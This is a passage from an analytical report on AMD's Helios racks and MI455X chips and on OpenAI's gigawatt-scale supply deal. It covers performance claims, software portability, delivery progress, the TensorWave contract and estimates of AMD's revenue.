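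The compute figures are for "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip works through every number. Chipmakers also quote higher figures for calculations that skip some of the numbers, but those aren't directly comparable with the figures here.

Power could matter more to OpenAI than anything else in the table, because OpenAI and AMD measure their deal in gigawatts. A rack that is 15% faster than another but uses 20% more electricity would give OpenAI less computing per gigawatt.

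In tests that AMD published, the MI455X fell short of its peak speeds. It reached 20 petaflops in FP4, half its advertised peak, on matrix multiplication, the core operation of AI models. It came closer to the peak when reading memory, at 20 of a possible 23.3 TB/s. Each chip exchanged data with others at 3.2 of a possible 3.6 TB/s, but AMD ran that test on four chips, not all 72.

GPUs normally run at only a fraction of their peak speed, but AMD's 15% lead in peak speed is small enough that Rubin could be faster in practice if it runs closer to its own limit. Shan and colleagues noted that AMD needs much more silicon than Nvidia for this slight advantage, which they attributed to a less efficient design. They still expected the standard MI455X to be competitive with Vera Rubin.

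#### The claimed lead in tokens

AMD also claimed that Helios produces 10% to 15% more tokens per chip than Vera Rubin, depending on how fast each user receives an answer, and up to 30% more tokens per dollar. According to the footnotes to AMD's launch announcement (2026), AMD modeled the performance of Helios on one AI model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and compared the result with figures that Nvidia had modeled, so neither claim comes from a side-by-side test.

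AMD's claim about cost also depends on a forecast of rental prices. If Helios produces 10% to 15% more tokens per chip and 30% more per dollar, AMD must have assumed that an hour on one of its chips would cost about 12% to 15% less. Roughly half of the per-dollar advantage therefore comes from the assumed price. OpenAI's own cost also depends on the confidential chip price and the value of the AMD shares it earns.

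### Is the MI455X ten times as fast as the MI355X?

Su's tenfold forecast at CES applied "across a wide range of models and workloads," according to Rev's transcript. She didn't name a model, workload or number format. She probably meant inference throughput, which she had mentioned in the previous sentence. AMD's press release that day didn't repeat the claim.

The rack specifications shown at CES were engineering projections from November 2025, according to a footnote on AMD's CES page, and they later changed. In January, Tom's Hardware reported a memory bandwidth of 1,400 TB/s for Helios, about a fifth less than the figure at launch.

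By July AMD had results from working chips. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the press release for the launch, advertised 34 times the token throughput of the MI355X. The test ran the Chinese AI model DeepSeek V4 Flash in FP4. AMD said the result was based on "measurements and calculations." The slides also showed smaller gains of 4 and 15 times, depending on how quickly each user received tokens.

The chip itself accounts for only part of a gain of ten times or more. Compared with the MI355X, it has 4 times the peak FP4 speed, 2.9 times the memory bandwidth and 1.5 times the memory. The rest must come from connecting more chips, better software or the choice of test. If the test requires a response speed that the older system can barely reach, that system can serve very few users, and almost any newer system will look many times better.

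Software could account for much of the claimed 34-fold gain. AMD reported that new software made the MI355X 3.3 times as fast on average at running three large models. The footnote to the 34-fold claim doesn't specify which software the MI355X used. If it was an older version, the comparison would overstate the new chip's advantage.

The keynote's claim of "up to" ten times falls within AMD's later range, but only for some kinds of use. For a service where total output matters more than speed for each user, a gain of about four times may be a better guide. These tests cover only inference, so they don't show how much faster Helios would train a model.

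### CUDA, ROCm and Triton

Nvidia's strongest defense against AMD may be CUDA, its software for running code on its GPUs. CUDA includes a programming language, a compiler that turns programs into chip instructions, and libraries of ready-made code for common operations. Developers have spent many years writing and tuning CUDA programs, which don't run directly on AMD chips. AMD's counterpart, ROCm, is mostly open source.

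Many AI developers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework that calls the right library for the chip. But the most demanding users also write their own kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on the GPU, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Writing a kernel in CUDA ties that part of the model to Nvidia's chips.

OpenAI created Triton, an open-source language for writing kernels. The programmer describes operations on whole blocks of numbers in Python-like code, and the compiler works out how to divide the work among thousands of parallel threads, which a CUDA programmer has to specify in detail. Triton can produce instructions for both Nvidia and AMD chips, so the same kernel can run on either.

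A kernel that gives the right answer on both chips may still be much slower on one of them. The best block size, for example, depends on how much fast memory the chip has beside its processors. Triton also doesn't handle work outside the kernels, such as dividing a model among 72 chips or assigning users' requests to them.

#### What moving a model involves

The weights are the easy part, because they are only numbers. They may need converting to a format that the new chip handles well. Engineers then have to:

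1. run the model's code with the ROCm version of PyTorch and find the operations that fail,
2. replace any kernels written for CUDA, or recompile and retune those written in Triton,
3. decide how to divide the model among the chips and set up communication between them,
4. check that the model gives answers of the same quality as before, since small differences in rounding can add up,
5. test the system under heavy use and improve its speed until it is worth the electricity.

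OpenAI's earlier work on AMD chips helps only partly with the MI455X, which ServeTheHome described as "a GPU unlike anything AMD has done before." Its instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's, so AMD and its customers need new low-level code and have to test both versions. Nvidia's customers have an easier time this year because Rubin's instructions are very similar to those of the previous generation.

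The change may make it easier to move code from Nvidia's chips to AMD's in the long run. Shan and colleagues called the new instruction set a clone of the one in Nvidia's older Hopper generation. The MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's chips do, whereas AMD's previous data center chips used groups of 64, so programmers have less to rethink in kernels designed around groups of 32.

#### The state of AMD's software

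AMD said at the July launch that PyTorch and vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, already worked on the MI455X. In a more cautious PyTorch endorsement on AMD's slides, an engineering director at Meta said that the core tests ran successfully and that full support was "on track."

Shan and colleagues, who use ROCm daily and report many of its bugs, found progress but also serious gaps. AMD had wanted to run nightly automated tests of vLLM on the MI455X by launch, but the target for the tests slipped to October. These tests catch changes that break the software before customers run into them. AMD's engineers didn't have enough GPUs for testing, and the GPUs kept moving between cloud providers. Nvidia had more than ten times as much stable capacity for testing.

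SemiAnalysis, which had once given AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia in AI chips, nevertheless saw "a great chance of success" if AMD solved its problems with rack production and test capacity. The gaps in open-source testing probably matter less to OpenAI than to a smaller customer, because OpenAI has the engineers to write and test its own software.

AI coding agents may also reduce the value of CUDA's head start. Shan and colleagues reported that Tom Brown, head of compute at the AI company Anthropic, described using its model Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software running on AMD hardware. In July AMD announced ROCm.ai, a set of tools that teach coding agents such as Claude and OpenAI's Codex to program its chips. AMD planned to release it in August.

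However, a model that runs on AMD's chips may still run slowly. A preview of ROCm.ai produced the 3.3-fold gain on the MI355X and made training 2.4 times as fast, both on unchanged hardware. The earlier software had therefore used less than half of the speed the chip could deliver. A customer who moves a model quickly and does no further optimization could lose far more performance than the difference between Helios and Vera Rubin.

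### OpenAI's part in the design

Su credited OpenAI's feedback at CES but didn't name any feature that came from it. Brockman gave only a hint, saying that a key question was the "balance of different resources on the GPU," which could refer to the proportions of computing power, memory and bandwidth. AMD's white paper mentions dozens of improvements based on customers' feedback but doesn't name the customers.

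Meta's influence is much easier to trace than OpenAI's. AMD developed the standard for the double-width rack with Meta, and most of Meta's orders are for a custom version of the MI455X with half the compute dies and half the memory stacks, according to Shan and colleagues. OpenAI may have had as much influence, but the evidence for it is a general remark at a promotional event.

The evidence of joint work on software is better. In July, AMD said it and OpenAI were using Triton and ROCm to optimize "GPT-class workloads" for the MI455X and Helios. AMD published no speeds for OpenAI's own models.

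## Deliveries to OpenAI since the keynote

OpenAI had its first Helios racks of MI400 chips running by 3 November 2026, according to AMD. This matches the 2026 start that the press reported at the time of the keynote. AMD has not said how many racks OpenAI has, but they are probably a small fraction of the first gigawatt.

### From a sample to a gigawatt

The launch of a chip says little about how far its delivery has come, so the table divides the process more finely.

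| Stage | What it means | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Engineers get early chips to test and write software for | AMD and OpenAI were tuning software for the MI455X by July |
| Full production | Factories make the final design for sale | Su announced it on 23 July |
| Volume shipment | Finished chips leave in quantity for customers or for companies that build racks | Began by 26 September |
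| Rack online | A customer has connected a rack to power, cooling and a network and is running software on it | First racks at five customers by 3 November |
| Gigawatt deployed | About 4,100 racks are running, if each draws 245 kilowatts | No sign that OpenAI had reached it |

"Online" is the loosest of these terms, since it can describe a single test rack or a hall with thousands of them.

### The production and shipment record

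AMD began planning the rollout with OpenAI well before the keynote. On an earnings call in November 2025, Su said the two companies were working several quarters ahead to secure electricity and components for the first gigawatt, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*.

On 23 July 2026, Su said in San Francisco that Helios was in full production and that shipments would start at the end of the third quarter. Sachin Katti, who ran computing strategy at OpenAI, joined her on stage. The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) quoted Katti as expecting to be "deploying Helios at massive scale starting towards the end of this year," with the pace accelerating through 2027. AMD (2026) said in its press release that day that OpenAI expected to bring its first racks online in the fourth quarter.

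AMD kept to this schedule. On 3 November, Su said that AMD had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" during the third quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had quickly brought their first Helios racks online (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). The quarter ended on 26 September, so if shipments began when Su had predicted, they covered only its last few weeks. Su didn't say how many chips she meant by "in volume".

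Su expected rack deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and other computer makers started selling Helios. Supermicro began shipping it in early November, according to Peddie's *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (2026).

Su also said that customers were running their latest models on the racks with "very strong performance," but gave no figures. AMD published results from an October test in which the MI455X produced 21,333 tokens per second per chip on the AI model DeepSeek-R1. AMD said this was up to 30% higher than Nvidia's published result for Vera Rubin. Peddie cautioned that AMD ran the test in its own laboratory and that it measured total output, not how quickly each user gets an answer. The test does not show how well OpenAI's racks work.

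### Whether OpenAI was first

Su listed the five customers in alphabetical order, which gives no clue as to who was first. The public record favors Meta. In July, when OpenAI was still planning for the fourth quarter, Meta had already begun testing its software on Helios racks, according to AMD. In late October Meta announced that its first racks were up and running, Wheatley (2026) reported in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*. (Wheatley calls them "Helion" racks, which is the name of another AMD system and probably a slip.)

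Some of the five, including OpenAI, may have been online for little more than testing. Anthropic had its first racks running by 3 November, but AMD's large sales to it were not due to begin until the first half of 2027. The next day, citing Reuters, 박 (2026) wrote in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* that Meta was testing early systems.

OpenAI was therefore one of the first customers, but there is no good evidence that it was ahead of the other four.

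### How much of the first gigawatt is in place

AMD doesn't publish unit sales of its AI chips, and Su didn't say in November how many racks or megawatts OpenAI had received. A rough calculation narrows down the amount. A hundred Helios racks would draw about 24.5 megawatts, or 2.5% of a gigawatt. If deliveries began at the end of September, AMD would have needed to ship OpenAI more than 300 racks a week to complete the gigawatt by the end of December, while also supplying at least four other customers.

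That is very unlikely. Su said on the November call that the increase in Helios production was still at an early stage, according to a translated record in Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). The warrant was also still unvested in late September, and its first tranche requires the whole gigawatt.

Most of the first gigawatt will therefore arrive in 2027 or later. This doesn't break the original agreement, which set no completion date, and it fits the plan Katti described in July. However, Katti spoke of "massive scale" toward the end of 2026, and neither OpenAI nor AMD had announced anything of that size by early December.

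### The TensorWave contract

On 16 November 2026 TensorWave, a cloud company in Las Vegas that uses only AMD's AI chips, announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing capacity for six years. The capacity will come from MI455X chips in Helios racks reserved for OpenAI. TensorWave expects to switch on the first part in the first half of 2027 and to finish by early 2028, as Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*. TensorWave was the first specialist AI cloud that the partners publicly named as a provider under the AMD deal.

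At 245 kilowatts per rack, 457 megawatts would power about 1,900 racks with 134,000 chips. TMTPost's *TensorWave与OpenAI签署六年协议，将提供457兆瓦AMD AI算力基础设施* specified that the 457 megawatts is the sites' IT capacity. Some of that power may go to storage and other equipment outside the racks, so the real number of chips may be lower. IT capacity excludes cooling and electrical losses. If those added a fifth, the sites would need about 550 megawatts from the grid.

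#### Who owns the chips

TensorWave will probably buy the GPUs. Nexithon Technologies' blog post *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) describes TensorWave as buying them, leasing or building the sites and paying for the power, while OpenAI commits to using the capacity. The companies haven't published the contract, so this is an interpretation, but cloud contracts usually work this way.

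OpenAI would then avoid paying for the chips up front, and TensorWave would have to find the money. If 6 gigawatts of chips cost $100 billion, as assumed earlier, 457 megawatts would cost about $7.6 billion. The chips alone would therefore cost more than twenty times the $350 million that TensorWave raised in June 2026, in a round co-led by AMD's venture arm.

#### Where the chips will go

TensorWave has said only that it will spread the capacity over several sites in the United States. It says it has secured more than 2 gigawatts of long-term data center capacity. According to Nexithon Technologies, TensorWave had planned to lease 222 megawatts at Fermi's Project Matador development, but the plan fell through earlier in November. TensorWave has a 20-megawatt agreement for sites in Pennsylvania and Arizona, which would cover less than a twentieth of what it has promised OpenAI.

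TensorWave had about 35 megawatts installed when it signed, so it has to expand its capacity roughly thirteenfold in little more than a year. It plans to grow its staff from 225 to more than 1,000 by the end of 2027. A delay at TensorWave would affect both AMD and OpenAI, because AMD can't install racks in a building without power.

The timing has another drawback for OpenAI, which will have committed to TensorWave's MI455X racks for six years. The last of them may start running when the MI500, the successor to the MI400 series, is already on sale. AMD plans to release the MI500 in 2027, and Katti has said that OpenAI will use it.

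#### Whether it counts toward the 6 gigawatts

The contract probably counts toward OpenAI's 6-gigawatt program with AMD. Dina reported that it falls under the companies' existing partnership, and Uday Ruddarraju, who runs OpenAI's computing infrastructure, said it advances that partnership. TensorWave's president, Piotr Tomasik, put it at about 8% of the program (457 / 6,000 megawatts = 7.6%).

Even so, Nexithon Technologies considered it unclear whether the 457 megawatts were part of the 6 gigawatts or in addition to them. Whether they count toward OpenAI's warrant depends on whether TensorWave is one of the "authorized purchasers".

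It is also uncertain whether the chips count toward the first gigawatt, though they are the right generation. If they do, they would make up 45.7% of it. OpenAI would have to place the other 543 megawatts elsewhere and might not complete the gigawatt until late 2027 or early 2028.

### OpenAI's other AMD sites

The racks that OpenAI had online by 3 November can't belong to the TensorWave contract, which starts in 2027, and neither Su nor Katti said where they are. When the companies announced their deal in October 2025, AMD said OpenAI would build a one-gigawatt facility for the MI450 chips, according to RTÉ. The TensorWave contract suggests that OpenAI is now spreading at least some of its AMD chips over many sites.

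Oracle and Microsoft are possible hosts, since both run Helios racks and rent out computing power. The 50,000 MI450 chips in Oracle's first order would fill about 690 racks and draw about 170 megawatts. But AMD presented them as a publicly available cluster and didn't link the order to OpenAI.

*OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September 2026 that both companies were also seeking much smaller facilities, of 20 to 30 megawatts, because their gigawatt-scale projects were running late. With liquid cooling, such a site could hold roughly 80 to 120 Helios racks. OpenAI would need 33 to 50 of these sites for a gigawatt of chips, so they could help until the larger projects are ready but would be a cumbersome way to deploy the whole order. They could house Nvidia's chips equally well.

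### What limits the pace

#### Components

AMD needs several scarce components for each MI455X. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the dies on silicon wafers. Advanced packaging then joins the dies to the twelve stacks of HBM, and a substrate connects the finished package to the circuit board. If any of these is missing, AMD can't complete the chip.

Wheatley reported that Su traveled to Taiwan in October 2026 to meet TSMC and other suppliers, and afterwards said AMD would increase its supply substantially in the coming year. Accounts of the November earnings call differ. Wheatley wrote that AMD had no trouble meeting demand, whereas Eastmoney reported that demand exceeded supply. According to Kovar, when an analyst asked about this directly, Su talked about securing components and didn't give a plain yes or no. AMD may well have had enough parts for the deliveries it had promised but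 not for everything customers would have bought.

AMD's inventory had risen to $11.5 billion, mostly in preparation for data center sales, according to Eastmoney. The increase could mean that a wave of deliveries was coming, but the total would also include parts waiting for a missing component.

AMD's own products compete for some of the same supplies. TSMC also makes AMD's Venice server processors, and AMD expected its server revenue to double in 2027. Each Helios rack contains 18 of these processors, so AMD can't simply favor the GPUs.

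AMD's new MI450X chip could ease the memory shortage. Introduced on 12 November, it has the same main processing power and memory bandwidth as the MI455X but uses eight stacks of HBM instead of twelve, so AMD could build 50% more chips with the same number of stacks. But each stack has to deliver data 50% faster, so the saving depends on how many of these faster stacks memory makers can produce. AMD has given no shipping date for the MI450X, and TensorWave's contract with OpenAI specifies the MI455X.

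#### Power and buildings

AMD's customers planned to deploy roughly 3 gigawatts of its chips in 2027. On the November call, an analyst asked whether they would have the money and land. Su replied that AMD had been planning with them and could see the land, power and data centers needed for 2027. "So we know where the GPUs are going," she said, according to Kovar. In the quoted answer, Su did not say whether customers could pay.

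Three gigawatts would be about 12,200 standard Helios racks, or 235 a week for a year. They would contain about 880,000 MI455X chips with 10.6 million stacks of HBM. Actual memory demand should be lower, because Meta's custom version has half as many stacks and some customers may choose the MI450X.

OpenAI would need much of this output to earn all its AMD shares. If it starts 2027 with only a small part of the first gigawatt, the average pace it needs rises to about 1.6 gigawatts a year. That is more than half of what AMD's customers together planned for 2027, and Meta and Anthropic also have gigawatt-scale agreements. OpenAI can fall short of that pace in 2027 and catch up later, but only if AMD's supply and the number of finished data centers keep growing.

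## What the deal adds to AMD's revenue

AMD earns money from the deal only when it ships chips, so the late start to deliveries has kept OpenAI's contribution small. OpenAI probably accounts for no more than $1 billion to $2 billion of AMD's roughly $52 billion in expected 2026 revenue. In 2027, OpenAI's purchases could reach $7 billion to $14 billion, or between a sixth and a third of AMD's forecast revenue growth.

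Reuters said at the time of the keynote that the deal would add billions of dollars a year to AMD's revenue. That statement is easy to misread because three different sums are being quoted: AMD's revenue from OpenAI, its revenue from all MI450 buyers, and the growth of the whole company, which is the largest.

### AMD's forecasts

In October 2025, AMD executives forecast tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue from the deal, and more than $100 billion over four years from OpenAI and other customers combined. AMD's strategy chief, Mat Hein, expected that "other people are going to come along with it" because of OpenAI's influence (RTÉ, *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI*, 2025).

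These two figures imply that other customers would contribute little of the revenue. If OpenAI paid $20 billion a year, the least that "tens of billions" can mean, it would account for $80 billion of the $100 billion over four years. The executives may have meant that OpenAI would reach that level only in the peak years.

A month later, on AMD's November earnings call, Su said the partnership with OpenAI could generate "well over $100 billion in revenue over the next few years," without mentioning other buyers (AMD, 2025). On the same call, she forecast "tens of billions in annual revenue in 2027" for AMD's entire AI chip business. AMD is therefore unlikely to have expected tens of billions from OpenAI alone by then.

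In February 2026, AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, told investors to expect "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" from the Meta deal (AMD, 2026). Su declined to be more specific, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026). Analysts at Wolfe Research put the deal's value at $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, or $90 billion to $120 billion for all 6 gigawatts (Neowin's *AMD lands massive 100+ billion GPU deal with Meta*).

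The Meta figure is only a rough guide to OpenAI's price because most of Meta's orders are for a smaller custom chip, and OpenAI negotiated its terms four months earlier.

### From gigawatts to dollars

The value of a gigawatt depends on how many racks it can power and what each rack costs:

revenue per gigawatt = (1,000,000 kW / power per rack) × price per rack

In July 2026, *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) put the price of a Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. At 245 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt of racks would cost $20.4 billion to $22.4 billion.

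Both inputs are uncertain. AMD hasn't published a price, and Digital Citizen's *AMD Helios AI Racks Could Cost Up to $5.5 Million* attributed the figure to an industry estimate. The same estimate put Nvidia's competing rack at $3.5 million to $4 million, which would make Helios about 40% more expensive. That difference is hard to reconcile with AMD's claim of more tokens per dollar, which seems to assume its chips rent for less than Nvidia's.

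TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree?* gave a much lower earlier price of $3 million for the Helios rack displayed at an industry event in October 2025. Memory may explain part of the increase, since the AI boom has pushed up the price of HBM and each rack contains 31 terabytes of it, as The Next Web pointed out. OpenAI signed its contract in October 2025 too, so it may be paying closer to the old price, unless the contract lets AMD pass on higher costs.

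Estimates of the power per rack also differ. *AMD Helios Challenges NVIDIA*, a blog post by the data center contractor Introl, gave about 140 kilowatts. This is almost certainly too low for the finished product, whose GPUs alone probably draw more. The last row of the table adds a fifth to each rack's power, in case the gigawatt also has to cover cooling and electrical losses.

| Power per rack | Racks per gigawatt | At $3 million each | At $5 million each | At $5.5 million each |
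|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 kW | 7,143 | $21.4 billion | $35.7 billion | $39.3 billion |
| 245 kW | 4,082 | $12.2 billion | $20.4 billion | $22.4 billion |
| 294 kW | 3,401 | $10.2 billion | $17.0 billion | $18.7 billion |

All of these results count as "double-digit billions," so AMD's phrase barely narrows the range. Wolfe's estimate fits the two lower rows best.

AMD may also receive less than the full price of a rack. It sold its server factories to Sanmina in October 2025 and made Sanmina its lead manufacturing partner for Helios. Dell, HPE and others also sell the racks, and Broadcom supplies the switches. If these companies together kept a fifth of the price, AMD's revenue at 245 kilowatts per rack would fall to $16–18 billion per gigawatt, well within Wolfe's range.

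#### Revenue per year

The annual figure depends just as much on how quickly OpenAI buys and whether it buys more than the one gigawatt it has committed to. The next table uses 245 kilowatts and the full price of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack.

| OpenAI's purchases | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 gigawatts in four years, about when the warrant expires | $122–135 billion | $31–34 billion |
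| 6 gigawatts in six years | $122–135 billion | $20–22 billion |
| 3 gigawatts in four years | $61–67 billion | $15–17 billion |
| Only the first gigawatt, over a year and a half | $20–22 billion | $14–15 billion |

The deal would add billions of dollars a year to AMD's revenue in every case, though in the last case that revenue would stop after 18 months. It would add tens of billions a year only if OpenAI bought most of the optional 5 gigawatts within a few years. Even then, the prices of later chips could change the total considerably.

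The TensorWave contract is the only part of OpenAI's program with a public schedule and a stated size. At the same prices, its 457 megawatts of racks would cost $9.3 billion to $10.3 billion, mostly in 2027. A price of $100 billion for all 6 gigawatts would imply only $7.6 billion for those racks, so these estimates are rough.

### What OpenAI contributed in 2026

AMD's revenue was $34.6 billion in 2025. In 2026, its revenue was $10.3 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, according to AMD (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $13.4 billion, and AMD forecast about $17 billion for the fourth. That would bring the 2026 total to about $52.2 billion, up 51% from 2025.

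Most of AMD's revenue growth came from its data center segment. Blackwood (2026) reported in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* that the segment's revenue reached $8.5 billion in the third quarter, almost twice as much as a year earlier. But AMD doesn't publish separate revenue figures for the segment's EPYC server processors and AI chips.

AMD's comments on the November 2026 earnings call allow a rough split of the segment's revenue between AI chips and server processors. According to Eastmoney, AMD expected AI chips to overtake server processors in the fourth quarter. Processors must therefore have brought in more than half of the segment's third-quarter revenue, or at least $4.3 billion. Kovar reported that Su also said processor sales to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled in a year. Processor revenue therefore grew by at least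 $2.1 billion, about half of the segment's total growth of $4.2 billion.

AI chips account for the rest, but AMD was still selling the older MI350 series, and the MI455X probably shipped only in the last weeks of the quarter. Data center revenue rose by $1.8 billion from the second quarter to the third, partly because processor sales grew. Unless sales of the older AI chips fell sharply, MI450 buyers together spent less than that. OpenAI was one of at least five buyers, so its share was probably a few hundred million dollars.

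Helios could make a large difference to AMD's revenue for the first time in the fourth quarter. If AMD's other businesses stay at their third-quarter level of $4.8 billion, data centers would bring in about $12.2 billion, more than $6 billion of it from AI chips. At the reported price, $1 billion buys about 190 Helios racks, which together draw 47 megawatts. OpenAI would have to receive almost 400 racks by the end of December to contribute $2 billion.

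OpenAI also buys AMD products outside the 6-gigawatt deal. It chose AMD's EPYC processors to run alongside its first custom AI chips, which it is developing with Broadcom, so AMD will earn some revenue even where OpenAI uses its own chip instead of an MI455X.

### How much of the 2027 growth is OpenAI's

AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, to at least $94 billion. It also expects server revenue to double and data centers to bring in over 80% of the total. The split below assumes that data center revenue is about $34 billion in 2026, slightly more than double the 2025 figure, and that half of it comes from processors and half from AI chips.

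| | 2026 | 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server processors | $17 billion | $34 billion | $17 billion |
| AI chips | $17 billion | $41 billion | $24 billion |
| PCs, gaming and other products | $18 billion | $19 billion | $1 billion |
| All of AMD | $52 billion | $94 billion | $42 billion |

On these assumptions, server processors would account for 40% of the growth, so OpenAI could account for at most about 60%, even if it bought every additional AI chip.

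Dividing $41 billion by the roughly 3 gigawatts that customers planned to deploy in 2027 gives about $14 billion per gigawatt, a third less than the estimate based on rack prices. AMD may be forecasting cautiously, the reported rack price may be too high, or customers may install fewer chips than planned. AMD records revenue when it delivers chips, which can be in the year before they go into service. The original value of the warrants should also reduce reported revenue, by up to about $4 billion per gigawatt for OpenAI.

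The $14 billion figure is nevertheless the best one for estimating OpenAI's share, because it is consistent with AMD's own forecast.

| OpenAI's purchases in 2027 | Revenue for AMD | Share of AMD's growth | Share of AMD's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 gigawatts | $7 billion | 16% | 7% |
| 1 gigawatt | $14 billion | 33% | 15% |
| 1.5 gigawatts | $21 billion | 49% | 22% |

The growth column does not account for OpenAI's small purchases in 2026. The first two rows are the most likely, since OpenAI may not complete its first gigawatt until late 2027 or early 2028. The third row would require OpenAI to take half of all the AMD chips planned for the year, which is faster than any schedule either company has announced.

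AMD's older forecasts also suggest that OpenAI isn't the main reason for the acceleration. In November 2025, a month after signing the OpenAI deal, AMD set a target of more than 60% annual growth for its data center business. By November 2026, its forecasts implied that the business would grow about 120% in 2027. Su attributed the latest increase to additional supply and to customers' larger plans for both server processors and AI chips. OpenAI may be among those customers, but Meta and Anthropic signed their gigawatt-scale agreements between those two dates.

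These calculations leave out OpenAI's indirect effect on AMD's sales of ordinary processors. AI agents need these processors to run software and search for information between calls to a model, and Su named OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, and Meta's agent, Muse, as examples of what drives demand for EPYC. Some of the processors that cloud companies buy will therefore serve OpenAI's users. The estimates also exclude any sales AMD won because OpenAI's order persuaded other companies to follow.

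### Why AMD's accounts may not name OpenAI

US accounting rules require a company to disclose in its annual accounts when a single customer brings in at least 10% of revenue. According to the *Segment Reporting* note in AMD's 2025 accounts, no customer reached that level in 2025 or 2024. One accounted for 18% in 2023, but it was a customer of the PC and gaming business.

For 2026 the threshold is about $5.2 billion, which OpenAI is very unlikely to have reached. The rule doesn't apply to quarterly reports, so AMD's 2027 annual accounts, due in early 2028, will be the first in which OpenAI could plausibly appear as a major customer.

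AMD's reported customer figures might not show how much it depends on OpenAI. If TensorWave buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI, AMD's customer is TensorWave. At $14 billion per gigawatt, the 457 megawatts would bring AMD $6.4 billion, less than 10% of its forecast 2027 revenue. OpenAI could obtain the rest of its chips through other cloud companies. AMD might then truthfully report that no customer accounted for 10% of its sales, even if it depended on OpenAI for 15%.

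### The effect on profit margins

AI chips seem to be slightly less profitable for AMD than its other products. 박 reported that the company forecast its adjusted gross margin, which leaves out some acquisition costs, would slip from 56% in the third quarter of 2026 to about 55% in the fourth. That is also the quarter in which AI chips overtake server processors.

The additional sales would earn a lower margin than AMD's average. Adjusted gross profit would rise from about $7.5 billion to $9.35 billion on $3.6 billion of extra revenue, a margin of roughly 51% on the increase. AMD rounds its margins to whole percentages, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower. The increase also includes processors, so the margin on Helios may be below 50%.

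A Helios rack contains many expensive parts that AMD has to buy from other companies, above all the memory. Eastmoney listed the rising cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) among the pressures on AMD's profits. If AMD promised OpenAI a fixed price in October 2025, it would have to absorb the increase.

Profits can rise even as gross margin falls, because research costs don't double when sales do. The data center segment's operating margin was 34% in the third quarter, up from 25% a year earlier, according to Blackwood. Its operating profit grew by $1.8 billion on $4.2 billion of additional revenue, or 43 cents for each extra dollar. But server processors produced much of that increase, so the ratio may not hold as Helios sales grow.

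### Dependence on a few buyers

AMD has disclosed the size of three large agreements for its AI chips: up to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Meta, and up to 2 gigawatts for Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta account for 86% of the total. If OpenAI postponed half a gigawatt from 2027 to 2028, AMD's 2027 revenue would be about $7 billion lower, unless other customers took the chips.

If OpenAI cancelled while demand exceeded supply, as it did in November 2026, AMD could probably find other buyers quickly. A cancellation would hurt much more if AI spending fell generally, because Meta, Anthropic and the cloud companies would probably cut their orders too. Server processors would offer less protection than in the past, since AI agents now drive much of their growth. AMD also expects industry-wide PC shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2027, and its gaming revenue was down 40% in the third quarter of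 2026.

When the US government restricted exports of the MI308, an AI chip for the Chinese market, AMD suddenly had chips it could not sell. It took a charge of about $800 million in the second quarter of 2025, and its gross margin dropped to 40%. It later recovered part of the money, which reduced the net cost for the year to about $440 million (AMD, 2026). AMD held $11.5 billion of inventory in the autumn of 2026, so a sudden fall in orders could cause far larger losses.

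## Whether OpenAI is AMD's anchor customer

OpenAI had a good claim to be AMD's anchor customer when Brockman appeared at CES in January 2026, because it had ordered early and had ordered more of AMD's new AI chips than any other announced buyer. By December, Meta's claim was at least as good. Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft had all made agreements with AMD after OpenAI did, but there is little evidence that OpenAI's order persuaded them.

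### What an anchor customer is

The term "anchor customer" resembles "anchor tenant" in property development. A department store that signs a lease before a shopping center opens helps the developer raise money for the building, and its shoppers attract smaller stores. Developers often charge it less rent in return.

For a chipmaker, an anchor customer is a buyer that

- commits itself before the chip has proved itself,
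- orders a large part of what the chipmaker can produce,
- influences the design, and
- brings in other buyers through its order.

A large buyer isn't necessarily an anchor customer. If a cloud company orders 100,000 chips after its competitors have used them for a year, the chipmaker earns a lot of money, but the order does little to establish the product in the market.

A reference customer is one whose experience the chipmaker can cite to other buyers, even if it buys very little. At CES, Luma AI was a better reference customer than OpenAI, which had made only limited use of AMD's earlier chips.

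People in the industry use the word more loosely. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Reuters in February 2026 that AMD had gained "a second anchor customer after OpenAI" in Meta. On a conference call the same day, Su said that the two companies "anchor AMD's AI strategy," according to the transcript from AMD (2026). ABI Research calls them "lighthouse" customers, a term that emphasizes the example they set for others.

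### OpenAI's claim in January and December

OpenAI clearly committed early. In October 2025 it agreed to buy the first gigawatt, and more than four months later AMD was still validating the MI450 and had not yet sent samples to customers. OpenAI took a risk on an unfinished product, although the shares AMD promised it offset some of that risk.

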